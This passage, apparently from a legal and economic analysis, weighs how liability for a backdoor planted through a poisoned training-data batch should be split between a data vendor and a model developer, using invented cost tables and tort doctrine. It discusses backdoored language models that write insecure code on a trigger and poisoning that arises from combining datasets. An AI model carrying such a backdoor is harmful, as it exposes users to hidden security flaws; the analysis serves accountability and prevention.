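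Suppose there is a 1% chance that a batch contains a backdoor that would cause $100 million in harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. The provider can spend $100,000 on checks that stop 40% of cases. The developer can spend $200,000 on checks that stop half of the remaining cases. The table also shows what happens if the developer's checks cost $400,000.

| Who checks | Expected harm | Total cost if developer's checks cost $200,000 | Total cost if they cost $400,000 |
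|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Vendor only | $600,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Developer only | $500,000 | $700,000 | $900,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 |

At the lower price, both companies should check. The developer's checks prevent $500,000 in expected harm if the vendor did nothing and $300,000 if the vendor checked, so they are worth their $200,000 cost either way. The vendor's checks prevent $400,000 if the developer does nothing and $200,000 if the developer checks, which is also more than they cost. Neither company can excuse itself by saying the other should have checked, because its own checks were worth doing whatever the other did.

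At the higher price, the developer should check only if the vendor hasn't, so it has a good excuse for not checking if the vendor has. The vendor has no such excuse, because its own checks are still worth more than they cost.

A developer may not know whether the vendor checked. If the probability that it did is *v*, the developer's checks prevent an expected harm of

$500,000 − $200,000*v*

This is more than $400,000 whenever *v* is below 0.5. A developer should therefore check for itself unless it thinks the vendor probably did. It could also ask for the vendor's test results at almost no cost, so a developer that merely assumed the vendor had checked has a poor excuse.

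The example also shows why it can be hard to prove what caused the harm. Suppose neither company checked. The vendor's checks would have had a 40% chance of stopping the backdoor, and the developer's a 50% chance. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the harm *probably* wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Each company could argue that its own checks weren't likely enough to have prevented the harm, although the two together would have had a 70% chance. If a court accepted both arguments, neither careless company would be liable, even though a single company that had skipped both checks could be.

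### How reliable the arithmetic is

All these results depend on numbers that nobody knows. The 1% chance is only an assumption, because there is no confirmed case of a backdoor from a paid vendor. If the true chance were 0.5%, the developer's checks would prevent $150,000 in expected harm after the vendor's own checks, which is less than their $200,000 cost. The developer's checks could also cost much less than that. Reading everything the filter flagged in the invented batch would take about 444 hours, or $44,400 at $100 an hour.

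Hand warned that the quantities in his formula are hard to estimate. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* adds that even small errors can substantially distort how much care people take, and counts this in favour of strict liability. A strictly liable company has to pay for the harm whether or not it was careful, so it has a reason to estimate the risk honestly, and the court doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

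Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence as the main basis for claims against developers, partly because it takes better account of how much the public gains from these models. But when a model behaves much like a criminal or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, he would let the injured person take the negligence case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A model that writes code with security holes when its input contains a trigger seems to qualify.

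Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A developer that audits its model thoroughly may produce evidence that opponents later use against it in court. He therefore thinks government or independent experts should also make sure developers investigate risks before anyone gets hurt.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

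The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Looking for a single cheapest avoider is misleading when two companies should take precautions, as in the example. The vendor spends 25 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents when it checks alone, and the developer spends 40 cents, which seems to favour making the vendor liable. But the total cost is $700,000 whichever company checks alone, and it is lower when both check.

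Liability also gives a company little reason to check its data if it can't pay the damages. If a vendor can lose at most $2 million and its checks lower the chance of harm by 0.4 percentage points, it would expect them to save it only $8,000. Even if the developer did no checking, the vendor would need at least $25 million at stake for spending $100,000 on checks to make financial sense.

A rich developer that was liable for all the harm would check the batch itself. It would also have a reason to pay for the vendor's checks, which would cost $100,000 and save it another $200,000. A vendor that was liable for everything could pay for the developer's checks in the same way, but few vendors could afford to. This is probably the best economic argument for letting users claim from the developer first. The argument holds only if the developer can confirm that the vendor does the checks.

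Splitting liability equally can produce worse results. If the developer always paid half the harm and the vendor had already checked the data, the developer's own checks would save it only $150,000, so it wouldn't spend $200,000 on them. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, illustrates this with two factories that pollute a lake. The pollution does 10 units of damage, and a filter costing 6 at either factory would prevent it. If each factory pays for only half the damage, or 5, neither buys a filter.

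One proposal is that only the careless parties should share the liability or, if none was careless, all the parties that caused the harm. This would work well in the data example because checking would cost the developer less than not checking. If the vendor did its own checks, a developer that skipped its $200,000 checks would face $600,000 in expected liability. A developer that did them would expect to pay $350,000, including the checks and an equal share of any remaining liability.

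Guttel and colleagues also show that companies can take too much care when each company's precautions are useful only if the other takes precautions too. Provenance records are a partial example. A worker's ID number helps the developer trace a poisoned example only if the vendor recorded it and the developer kept it. The excuse that the other company did nothing is more reasonable here, because a developer can't keep ID numbers that the vendor never supplied.

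### Four versions of the invented case

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that responsibility in an AI supply chain should depend on each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. The paper is about organisations that use AI under regulation, but the same four factors help separate the data provider's blame from the developer's.

| Version | Provider's blame | Developer's blame |
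|---|---|---|
| The vendor lied about its workers | Heavy | Only for checks it should have done anyway |
| The developer skipped all checks | Only for any carelessness of its own | Heavy |
| No known test could find the poison | None if it supervised its workers properly | None if it bought and tested properly |
| The backdoor needed two suppliers' data | None for an honest, careful supplier | Depends on whether it should have tested the mixture |

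Suppose the developer asked who would write the examples, and the vendor said its own vetted staff would, although it had already hired the subcontractor. The lie kept the developer from refusing the batch or checking it more closely. If the developer's checks cost $400,000 and the vendor had also falsely claimed to have checked the data itself, the developer could reasonably have skipped its own checks, and the vendor would deserve blame for the loss of both sets. If the developer's checks cost only $200,000, they were worth doing even if the vendor was telling the truth, so the lie doesn't excuse skipping them. It also doesn't excuse ignoring an obvious warning, such as a price too low to pay vetted staff.

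In the version where the developer skipped all checks, the developer deserves most of the blame among the companies if the vendor reviewed a reasonable sample and disclosed the subcontractor, because ordinary security scans might well have caught the insecure code. If the vendor was also careless, it is still fully to blame for its own carelessness. That carelessness is worse if the vendor knew that the developer never checked anything, because the vendor's own checks would then have prevented twice as much expected harm.

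If no known test could have found the poison, neither company is to blame for missing it, because "ought implies can". Both can still be to blame for neglecting precautions that don't depend on finding poison, such as limiting how much one worker contributes. The worker and the outsider are still guilty, so this isn't what the philosophers Braham and van Hees call a "responsibility void", a harm for which none of the people who caused it is responsible.

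Somebody has to bear the loss when the provider and the developer both took proper care. Economists call this residual liability. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) treats the question of who bears it as separate from the question of who pays for carelessness. The developer is the best candidate, for the same reasons that it should pay for the risks of outsourcing.

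The developer bears the most responsibility when a backdoor arises only from combining two suppliers' data, as in "Homeopathic Learning", because only the developer could see both datasets and test the mixture. The supplier of the clean data did nothing wrong, and the other supplier is to blame only if it planted the poisoned data or supervised its workers carelessly.

If nobody planted anything, for instance because the backdoor came from an odd trait in a chatbot that one supplier was permitted to use, there may be no one who is responsible. Before Clarke and colleagues published their results in November 2026, a developer had little reason to suspect that clean data could activate such a trait. A large developer now has a much weaker excuse for not testing the mixture.
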